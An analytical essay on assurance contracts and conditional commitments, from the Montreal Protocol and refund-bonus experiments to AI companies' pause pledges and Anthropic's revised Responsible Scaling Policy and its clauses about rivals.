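A threshold determines when an agreement takes effect, but it gives outsiders no reason to join. The Montreal Protocol gave them one by restricting trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Later rules also barred members from exporting CFCs to non-members or importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

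In *Environment and Statecraft*, the economist Scott Barrett counts the Protocol among the few environmental treaties that succeeded, because it changed the incentives of the states it covered. In his account, trade limits made joining more attractive as membership grew. To take an invented example, suppose a country would lose 10 by joining, after counting its own share of the benefit, and would lose 0.5 for every country it could no longer trade with. Suppose also that n of the 100 other countries have joined. If it stays out, it loses 0.5n because it can't trade with the members. If it joins, it loses 10 plus 0.5 for each of the 100 − n outsiders. Joining is better once n exceeds 60.

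The trade limits turn a country's decision into an assurance game, in which it wants to join if most others do and stay out if most others don't. Without the limits, it would be better off staying out however many others joined. Early members would still suffer if membership stalled at 30, but the threshold prevents this because the treaty binds nobody until 70 countries have joined.

The members also had to be willing to apply the limits. They were, because CFCs were a small part of world trade and because the limits protected the members' own chemical companies by keeping production from moving to non-members.

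Money also played a part. India was planning to expand its use of CFCs and at first refused to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay poorer countries' costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both also faced a shrinking market for their products then, so it's unclear from their decisions whether the fund or the market mattered more. Every member of the UN has now joined.

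Trade is harder to use this way against a problem that runs through the whole economy. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, faulted Kyoto for failing to enforce either participation or compliance, but warned that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy. Countries can stop trading refrigerants with an outsider without much harm to themselves, but the outsider might not believe a threat to stop trading steel. Barrett recommended breaking the climate problem into separate, linked agreements, including some on individual gases.

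The Kigali Amendment of 2016 applied this approach to hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, which it did in 2019. Its ban on trade with countries outside the agreement needed 70 and starts in 2033. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, which Barrett co-wrote, credits this design with making ratification attractive to every country, and notes that the amendment won support from both parties in the US Senate.

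### Assurance contracts

Economists have studied the same device in much smaller settings. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, imagined neighbours who want a streetlight. Each offers any amount. If the offers cover the cost, the collector buys the light, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that under certain conditions this scheme always raises enough for a light that is worth its cost, although economists had expected such voluntary schemes to raise too little.

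This happens because a neighbour who gives a dollar less when the offers exactly cover the cost gets no light at all, whereas in an ordinary collection they would keep the dollar and get a slightly dimmer light. The proof must also rule out the outcome in which everyone offers nothing because they expect the others to offer nothing. Bagnoli and Lipman did this by excluding outcomes that would not survive small mistakes by the other players. If there is even a slight chance that the others will offer almost enough, a neighbour may as well offer the rest, since an offer that fails costs nothing. They also assumed that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which they called a very strong assumption.

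Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, took the bad outcome more seriously. He described a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. A villager who works on the dike alone wastes effort worth 100. If the others build it, a villager gets 900 for helping and 950 for staying home. Villagers may therefore stay home because they fear their work will be wasted or because they hope to get the dike without helping.

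If the mayor promises to start only when enough workers turn up, the first reason disappears but the second remains. Requiring everyone to turn up removes both, and everyone helping becomes a stable outcome, but so does nobody helping. With 25 villagers, there are more than 33 million stable outcomes, and the town gets its dike in only one of them. If agreeing takes a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, only two stable outcomes remain, in which either everyone agrees or no one does.

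Tabarrok's remedy was the dominant assurance contract, which pays signers if too few others sign. Suppose five rivals are considering restraint that would be worth 100 to each. Complying costs each signer 60. If too few sign, nobody has to comply and each signer receives 5. The table shows one rival's payoffs from signing and refusing.

| Other parties that sign | All five needed: sign / refuse | Three needed: sign / refuse |
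|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| 2 | 5 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| 3 | 5 / 0 | 40 / 100 |
| 4 | 40 / 0 | 40 / 100 |

If all five must sign, each does best by signing, whatever the others do. A signer gets 40 if the other four sign and 5 otherwise, while a party that refuses gets nothing either way. Without the payoff of 5, nobody signing would also be a stable outcome.

If three signatures are enough, exactly three parties sign. Each of the three gets 40 and would get nothing if it withdrew, because the contract would fail. The other two get 100 and have no reason to join. As before, the outcome in which nobody signs is stable without the 5 and unstable with it. The lower threshold has one advantage if restraint by three really does bring everyone the full benefit, which is that the five gain 320 between them, against 200 when all of them bear the cost.

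But the contract doesn't specify which three parties will sign, and everyone would rather be one of the other two. If they can't settle this, and each signs with a probability that makes signing and refusing equally attractive, then without the payment each party signs about 45 percent of the time and the contract succeeds about 41 percent of the time. The payment of 5 raises the success rate only to about 46 percent, and a payment of 20 to about 54 percent. A payment for failure is therefore very effective at getting unanimous agreements started but much less effective against free riding.

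### Who would pay the 5?

In Tabarrok's version, an entrepreneur pays the signers if the contract fails and charges them a fee if it succeeds. The entrepreneur expects to profit because a well-designed contract does not fail. Tabarrok compares the payment to deposit insurance, which seldom has to pay out because its existence stops bank runs. In the five-party example where everyone must sign, the entrepreneur would owe four signers at most 20 in total if the contract failed, and could charge each party almost 40 if it succeeded.

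Rival governments or companies are unlikely to pay an entrepreneur for arranging their restraint, so the money would more plausibly come from a foundation, an insurer or a government that wants the agreement. The parties could fund it themselves by each paying in advance, but they would first have to agree to do so.

The organiser also has to know what the parties want. Suppose one of the five values joint restraint at only 50. It refuses, because complying would leave it 10 worse off, while the other four sign and collect 5 each. A rival that would rather race defeats the contract in the same way. Tabarrok worked out a case in which people's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum. Even if the good costs nothing to produce, the contract that earns the most for the organiser of a large group succeeds only half the time. The post *Scaling laws for dominant assurance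 contracts* similarly argues that such contracts are unlikely to raise much money unless someone can identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

An offer to pay may signal that a promoter expects the project to succeed. *Signaling Quality* argues that promoters of strong projects are more willing to make the offer because they are less likely to have to pay. By the same reasoning, a government that put up money for a restraint agreement would show that it expected the others to sign.

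### Experiments with refund bonuses

The payment for failure, which experimenters call a refund bonus, has done well in laboratories. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, ran the first experiment and found that people responded to the bonus broadly as the theory predicts, with some systematic errors. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, ran a larger experiment with students in groups of ten. Each student learned privately what a project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars. A project needed 300 in total, and students had two minutes to pledge as often as they liked while watching the total rise. Every project was worth more to its group than it cost, and the average value was 600.

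| Bonus if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of any pledge | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

With a plain refund, more than half of these worthwhile projects therefore failed, often by a wide margin. This supports Tabarrok's worry about the bad outcome over Bagnoli and Lipman's reasons for ruling it out. The experiment does not contradict the 1989 proof, because the students did not know each other's valuations, but real rivals do not know each other's valuations either.

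Without a bonus, students who saw few early pledges tended to stop pledging, and projects that started slowly usually failed. A bonus for any pledge raised more money but also encouraged waiting, and some groups ran out of time in a last-second rush. The early bonus avoided much of this delay. Its success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other bonus, but it cost less, averaging about 13 experimental dollars per project compared with 21. If the organiser could build the project for 10 percent less than the target, the early bonus would roughly pay for itself through the extra successes.

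A 2026 experiment comes closer to the problem of holdouts. *Breaking Ground* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post by Tabarrok about work with the same two economists, describes owners deciding whether to sell assets that are worth more together. The deal needs a minimum number of sellers, and an owner who refuses can earn more if enough others accept. By the second half of the sessions, a refund bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 percent, and groups reached the minimum nearly twice as often as without it. The effect was much larger than in the five-party calculation, although the payoffs were different.

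All of these experiments used small sums. Participants also could not take back money they had pledged, whereas a government that signs a treaty can still cheat.

### "I will if you will"

Rivals sometimes try to do without an organiser by making promises that refer to each other. If each promises to match the other, the outcome is ambiguous, because they also keep their promises if neither acts. Some other combinations of promises are impossible to keep. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Similarly, if one player promises to match the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises.

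Their solution is to make each promise depend on what the other side promises, not on what it does. They illustrate it with a divorcing couple who can each hire one of two kinds of lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side also hired a flexible one and is aggressive otherwise. The lawyers know each other's type, so every pair of hires leads to exactly one outcome. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than hiring a tough one, and if both spouses do it, they cooperate in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma.

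Kalai and colleagues then prove a general theorem for two players. For any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure against a hostile opponent, some pair of conditional commitments makes the outcome stable, even though both players remain free to make no commitment. Such commitments can therefore work in principle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that rivals will choose the good ones, because the same set of commitments also makes many worse outcomes stable. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players who have secrets and can promise to reveal them under certain conditions.

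A conditional contribution mechanism is a more practical version for larger groups. Each participant names the smallest total at which they will contribute, and an organiser carries out the largest set of contributions that meets everyone's conditions. If either acting or not acting would satisfy a set of matching promises, this rule removes the ambiguity by choosing acting.

Suppose that when one of five parties holds back, it loses 60 and every party, itself included, gains 25. If two hold back, each of them ends up 10 worse off than if nobody had, but if three do, each of them ends up 15 better off. A party can therefore safely say "I will if at least three of us do". If three parties say this, a fourth insists on all five and the fifth refuses, the organiser binds the first three. If all five insist on five, everybody holds back and gains 65, and nobody can benefit from the others' restraint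 without holding back too.

Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Reischmann and Andis Sofianos set out the general form in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (2022). They showed that if people stick to safe promises and keep adjusting them over repeated rounds, they can settle only on outcomes that leave no gains unused. In their laboratory experiment, people contributed more under the mechanism than when they chose directly how much to give. Participants need several rounds to learn which conditions to set, but rivals deciding whether to build a dangerous technology may get only one.

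Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels tested a simpler condition in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021). Groups of people with different costs and benefits negotiated over contributions to a shared good. In one version, each person proposed a single level for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all. Proposing a higher level is fairly safe under this rule, because a person contributes that much only if everyone else has proposed at least as much. In other versions, they negotiated individual pledges, as in the Paris climate agreement, or a package with a different target for each person, as in Kyoto. The single common level produced the most cooperation, whether or not the experimenters enforced the result, and enforcement increased cooperation most in that version.

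The single level also has a weakness, since the least ambitious member sets it for everyone. It suits a group whose members want roughly the same thing, or one that can leave out its most reluctant member.

### What a bare promise is worth

All of these schemes need someone to enforce the promises. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that talking without enforcement might not be enough even in an assurance game, where Schelling thought it could be.

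His argument applies to the earlier assurance game. A rival wants the other side to hold back whatever it plans to do itself. If it plans to hold back too, it will get 3 instead of 0, and if it secretly plans to adopt, it will get 2 instead of 1. Both kinds of rival will therefore promise restraint, so the promise does not help anyone tell them apart.

The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If adopting alone were worth only 0.5 instead of 2, perhaps because it would mean facing the technology's dangers alone, a rival that meant to adopt would want others to adopt too, so it would have no reason to make a false promise. Promises are therefore more believable when nobody wants to be the only one with the technology.

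Gary Charness tested the argument in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), using a game with Aumann's structure. One player could send the other a message about what they were going to do. When players sent the message before choosing, most messages promised the cooperative choice, most senders kept their word, and pairs usually reached the better outcome. When senders chose first, the messages helped much less. Under Aumann's argument, the order should make no difference, because the sender has the same reason to lie in both cases.

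One explanation is that people who announce a plan before acting feel bound by it, while those who have already acted are only trying to influence the other player. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton found more support for Aumann in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001). They compared two coordination games and found that messages helped less in the one where a player who planned not to cooperate would still gain from persuading the other to cooperate.

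Bare promises therefore carry some information, at least between students with little at stake. They are probably less informative between organisations that have already begun to build, because these organisations resemble the senders who had chosen what to do before they spoke.

### Leaving TikTok together

Many social media users say they are in the same position as Schelling's hockey players. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth measured this in money by surveying more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked about having the other students at the same university deactivate too. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers could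 carry out some of their choices.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Users who would be better off if the platform did not exist | 64% | 48% |

Much of the platforms' value to their users came from not being left out. An ordinary market study would have measured only the first row and concluded that users valued the platforms highly. Students without an account were willing to pay even more than users for the others to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

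These answers show that many students would welcome a joint exit, but not that the exit would last. If students would want to return once the others had left, the group is in a prisoner's dilemma and needs some way to keep people out. Otherwise, a threshold pledge could be enough. The students were also asked about only four weeks, and they might answer differently about leaving for good.

In 2017, a group of parents in Texas started Wait Until 8th, a pledge not to give a child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. Basic phones are allowed. The pledge takes effect once ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed, and the organisers then tell those families who the others are. Tens of thousands of families have signed. A later walkout pledge among AI researchers has the same basic form.

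The organisers were right to count families by grade, since children compare themselves with their classmates, not the whole country. Ten families may be too few, though. In a grade of 100, they can activate the pledge while the other 90 children get smartphones, and the ten children without them may feel almost as left out as before. Barrett's reasoning about trade suggests setting the threshold where waiting becomes easier than giving in. That point probably depends more on what a child's close friends do than on any fixed number.

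Nobody checks whether families comply or penalises those that don't, although classmates would quickly notice a new phone. The organisers count signatures, but no published study appears to have tracked how many signers kept the promise. Even a high compliance rate would be hard to interpret, because the parents who sign are likely to be those who already meant to wait. A fair test would take similar grades that either just reached ten signatures or fell just short, and count the smartphones in each a few years later.

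## 2018 to June 2026: AI developers' promises, from fixed limits to conditions on rivals

Between 2018 and June 2026, the leading AI companies made many promises to hold back. Unlike the Texas parents' smartphone pledge, none of these promises was set to take effect only once a certain number had signed. Most companies promised to stop at a level of danger that they would assess themselves. Many also added clauses that let them relax their safeguards if rivals were careless, or committed them to more caution if rivals were careful.

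### OpenAI's charter and the pause letter

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

OpenAI's promise was meant for the end of a race, when a developer that is behind but keeps competing forces the leader to hurry. It does not bind OpenAI while the company is ahead. It also lets OpenAI decide whether a rival's values are good enough, and competitors seldom judge each other generously.

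In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and it asked governments to impose one if developers did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, founded a new AI company, xAI, in March, and Google said in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini.

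Most of the signers did not train large models, so their signatures could not reassure the companies that did. The letter also had no option for a company to commit to pausing once the others agreed. Such a commitment might have required little of OpenAI, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

### If-then commitments

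Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy as based on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. If the safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause.

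Holden Karnofsky, who had helped the AI evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a company names an AI capability and the safeguards it would require, and promises to delay release or development if the safeguards aren't ready. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on such a commitment, because a sceptic who expects AI never to reach the capability also expects the company never to have to act on the promise.

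Once the danger appears, however, an if-then commitment becomes unilateral restraint, and the company that keeps it may fall behind. METR foresaw this in 2023, and Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes its advice that companies write in some flexibility. Under that advice, a company might continue its work if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

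In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu accepted a common set of if-then commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set its own thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. No company's promise depended on the others keeping theirs, and nobody could penalise a breach.

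The commitments led companies to write policies. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that by early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union had drawn on these frameworks for their laws.

### Pausing together when one model fails a test

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed four versions of a scheme that keeps the if-then trigger without leaving one company to stop alone. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. The developers then study the capability and build safeguards, and resume only once they meet agreed safety standards.

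| Version | How a pause begins | What holds developers to it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides whether to join in | Public pressure |
| Agreement | A failed test triggers a pause that developers have agreed in advance | The agreement |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests several developers' models, and one failure pauses them all | Their agreements with the auditor |
| Law | Developers must run tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities | The regulator's penalties |

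The scheme changes a developer's incentive to search its own model thoroughly for dangers. Under a unilateral if-then commitment, a developer that finds a danger falls behind rivals that have not looked for one. If everyone pauses together, the finding delays the developer without putting it behind its rivals. The voluntary version protects developers least, because the first company to report a failure can't be sure that the others will stop.

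A shared auditor could also compare test results without showing one company's models to another. The versions that depend on agreements among competitors raise competition-law questions, and the fourth needs a government willing to act. By June 2026, the leading developers had adopted none of the last three.

### Clauses about careless rivals and careful ones

Companies instead referred to rivals in their own policies, mostly as a reason to do less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions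 are strict, but if several companies each kept their safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer, they could all end up near its level.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations took similar ones, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Under Meta's framework of the same month, the company would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the rule might not cover a model that added nothing to what a rival had already released.

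Anthropic also had such a clause. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened it to cover cases where another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

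A company can promise stronger safeguards if its rivals are careful, or include a clause permitting weaker ones if they are careless. These commitments sound similar, but they lead to different results when the company cannot tell what its rivals are doing, as is usual in AI.

| What a company knows about its rivals | Its safeguards under a permission to weaken | Its safeguards under a promise to match |
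|---|---|---|
| Their safeguards are strong | Strong | Strong |
| It cannot tell | Strong | Weak |
| Their safeguards are weak | May be weak | Weak |

Suppose two companies know nothing about each other's safeguards. If each has only a permission to weaken its safeguards when a rival does, both keep strong safeguards until one sees evidence that the other's are weak. But if they have only promised to match a rival's stronger safeguards, both can keep weak ones without breaking that promise, since each is waiting for evidence that the other's are strong. The permission can still lead to weaker safeguards if a company too readily concludes that its rivals' are weak, which is why OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation matters.

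### Why Anthropic dropped its fixed pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). To explain the change, it cited a collective action problem: the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without any, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this had not yet happened but that it wanted to prepare for it.

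The company therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised unconditionally to keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It turned stronger measures, such as securing a model against theft by well-resourced states, into recommendations to the industry. Williams and Freund, who write for the AI governance research group GovAI, point out that Anthropic had begun from strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, but now began from weaker ones that it would strengthen if rivals did the same or if it had a clear lead. This moved Anthropic from the middle column of the table above to the right-hand one.

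One of two other reasons Anthropic gave in its announcement was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. In May 2025 it had turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that its models were of little use to someone making a biological weapon. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, even a large randomised trial had not produced compelling evidence that the danger was high. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could not make a strong case while it was unsure of the danger.

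DuPont's promise about CFCs had a similar weakness, since the company never said how much evidence it would require. Anthropic stated its thresholds in advance, but the tests still could not settle whether a model had crossed them.

The other reason was how much stronger security would slow the company down. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the security needed against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, wrote that its leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its AI would be capable enough to require protection against such hackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection so quickly without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing the business just as much.

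Karnofsky's own view differs from the policy's in one respect. He wrote that a slowdown might be right for Anthropic if the rest of the industry would behave similarly, but he found this implausible and did not think of the race as a coordination problem. If he meant that some rivals would race whatever assurances they received, a conditional promise would seldom have any effect, however well worded.

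### The three scenarios

The policy's Appendix A contains the new promises about rivals. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Scenario | Evidence it requires | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
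| All close competitors have strong safety | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it greatly reduces an important risk and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

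The first promise doesn't require Anthropic to fall behind, because the obligation ends if a competitor catches up. It would complement OpenAI's charter. If a lagging developer stopped competing, as OpenAI promised to do under certain conditions, the leader would keep its lead and would therefore have to keep delaying until it could show that its model was safe. However, the leader would need clear evidence of what its rivals were about to build, and they do much of that work in secret.

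The second scenario requires unanimity. If Anthropic had four close competitors and only three had excellent safety, this promise would no longer bind Anthropic. If each of the four independently had an 80 percent chance of providing the strong evidence, all four would do so only about 41 percent of the time. Requiring every competitor to qualify protects Anthropic from exploitation but lets the least willing one decide whether the promise binds, much as the test ban treaty depends on all 44 required states.

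The second scenario also does not require Anthropic to pause because its competitors have, even if all of them pause for their own reasons. Anthropic has to match their safety, and has to delay only while it falls short. The third scenario is the most likely to apply in ordinary times, because it covers any model and needs only one competitor to do something better, but it also requires the least of Anthropic.

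Anthropic itself judges whether any of the three scenarios applies, and acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to know and will have to use its best judgement. Its chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy approve the regular risk reports on its models. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must also approve the report. Anthropic must seek an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, but the reviewers can only comment.

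The three promises remain in place after several revisions. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in circumstances the policy did not cover. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in such circumstances, and leaves the scenarios unchanged.

That version defines a highly capable model differently, though. The definition is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research. It excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but the overall pace of progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic's main reason was that the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration,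 but the narrower definition also means that the first two promises take effect later.

### Critics and defenders

The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from April 2026, argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, making future agreements between laboratories and with governments harder. It considers admitting this openly better than breaking the promises quietly later, but concludes that Anthropic now offers only statements of intent. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

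Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that stopping alone while competitors went ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Karnofsky added that a company can commit itself to the wrong thing. He argued that the old policy was pushing Anthropic towards desperate security projects that would probably waste resources, and was distorting its assessment of risk. Williams and Freund explain this distortion by pointing out that a company has a reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would trigger a very costly pause.

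Karnofsky also wrote that Anthropic had always kept a way out, though he accepted that the company had let people believe otherwise. Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how clear the way out had been. One quoted the definition of an if-then commitment, under which companies delay "if needed", and thought it would be strange to read those words as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

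The October 2024 clause did let Anthropic lower its safeguards, but only after another developer had created a serious risk. The rewrite lets Anthropic reach a dangerous capability first, without the safeguards it once considered necessary, because rivals might do so later. This change goes further than making an existing exception more visible.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because losing the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to favour it, on balance, because of the new public reports and because a promise that a company would not keep is worth little. But they also argued that if the problem is collective, as Anthropic reasoned, only rules for everyone can solve it, so Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

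A reader commenting on the April essay suggested that Anthropic could sell OpenAI an option to exchange two OpenAI shares and $1,000 for one Anthropic share. If OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic broke its word and pulled ahead, Anthropic's shares would rise relative to OpenAI's and the option would pay off. In the earlier assurance game, this raises the payoff from being left behind, so OpenAI would need less confidence that Anthropic would keep its word before slowing down. But the option would compensate OpenAI's owners only for lost profits, and would do nothing for anyone harmed by the technology.

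### "We expect that we would slow down"

The scenarios in Appendix A left open what Anthropic would do if its rivals actually stopped. The company addressed this on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a statement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, its research arm on AI's effects on society. They reported that Anthropic's model Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase, and warned that AI might soon design its own successors. They thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. They wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if rival frontier developers did the same and there were systems to verify it.

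The statement asked for the ability to pause and predicted what Anthropic would do if that ability existed. News reports made this sound more definite. The headline of Nolan's article said Anthropic was urging a global pause, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described a call for the major laboratories to slow down or stop.

A sincere prediction can turn out wrong without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose a rival takes "expect" to mean an 80 percent chance. That is easily enough in the first version of the assurance game, where holding back is worthwhile at a chance of 50 percent. If being left behind is a catastrophe and the rival needs a chance of 5/6, or about 83 percent, then 80 percent falls just short. The word "expect" would matter less with good verification, because the rival would soon see whether Anthropic had stopped.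 Anthropic revised its policy five weeks later but did not turn the expectation into a commitment.

The verification does not exist yet. Favaro and Clark wrote that a training run uses general-purpose equipment and is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that inspection can work, but noted that such systems and the trust behind them took decades to build, and thought there would not be that much time with AI. The institute promised to research verification and to hold discussions with governments, other companies and outside researchers. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

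Favaro and Clark said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but they didn't propose answers. They wanted "multiple" well-resourced laboratories "at or near the frontier" to take part, from several countries, but didn't say how many or which. A pause by American companies alone might satisfy one reading of "at or near the frontier" but not another.

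Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already given a similar answer at Davos in January 2026. When a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too, he replied, "I think so." His answer and Anthropic's are encouraging, because they suggest that at least two leading developers see themselves in an assurance game. But if each waits for the others, nobody will pause, even if both are sincere. An agreement that took effect once enough parties had signed would avoid this problem, but neither company had offered to sign one.

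### Marketing, or a real offer?

The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the June statement was more strategic marketing than a serious attempt to restrain anyone, and that tracking private data centres and research around the world is far harder than monitoring nuclear plants. Nolan noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share offering a week earlier, at a valuation of $965 billion, and thought that companies preparing to sell shares were unlikely to agree on a pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety to win regulations that would slow its rivals, which the company denies.

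The timing proves little either way, because a claim that AI is about to build itself may excite investors, while an announced willingness to stop building it should worry them. Aumann's argument about bare promises is a better reason for caution, since a company that secretly meant to race would also say it was ready to pause. A company would reveal more about its intentions by paying for verification or by letting outsiders into its own data centres first, because either step would hurt a company that planned to cheat.

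Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), proposed a test that needs no agreement among companies. The laboratory with the best model would not use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard, who does not himself want a slowdown, argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition, and that Anthropic was doing the opposite. But others could use the model to build a better one, and the frontier would then move unless the new leader accepted the same rule. His proposal would therefore prevent one company from pulling far ahead, but would slow AI overall only if every likely leader agreed to it.

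### A walkout by researchers

A May 2026 proposal would give the decision to the companies' researchers through an assurance contract. They would pledge to walk out, and the pledges would take effect only once enough people at each company had signed. If one researcher resigns alone, the employer can hire someone else, as in Glover's example of the weapons scientist, but it is much harder to replace a large share of the staff at once.

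Counting pledges company by company protects the more cautious employers. Under a single industry-wide threshold of 1,000, for instance, 900 of the signers might come from one company, which would be crippled while its rivals carried on. But with separate counts, low sign-up at the company whose staff are least worried can block the walkout everywhere. People who care about safety may already have gathered at certain companies, so this could easily happen.

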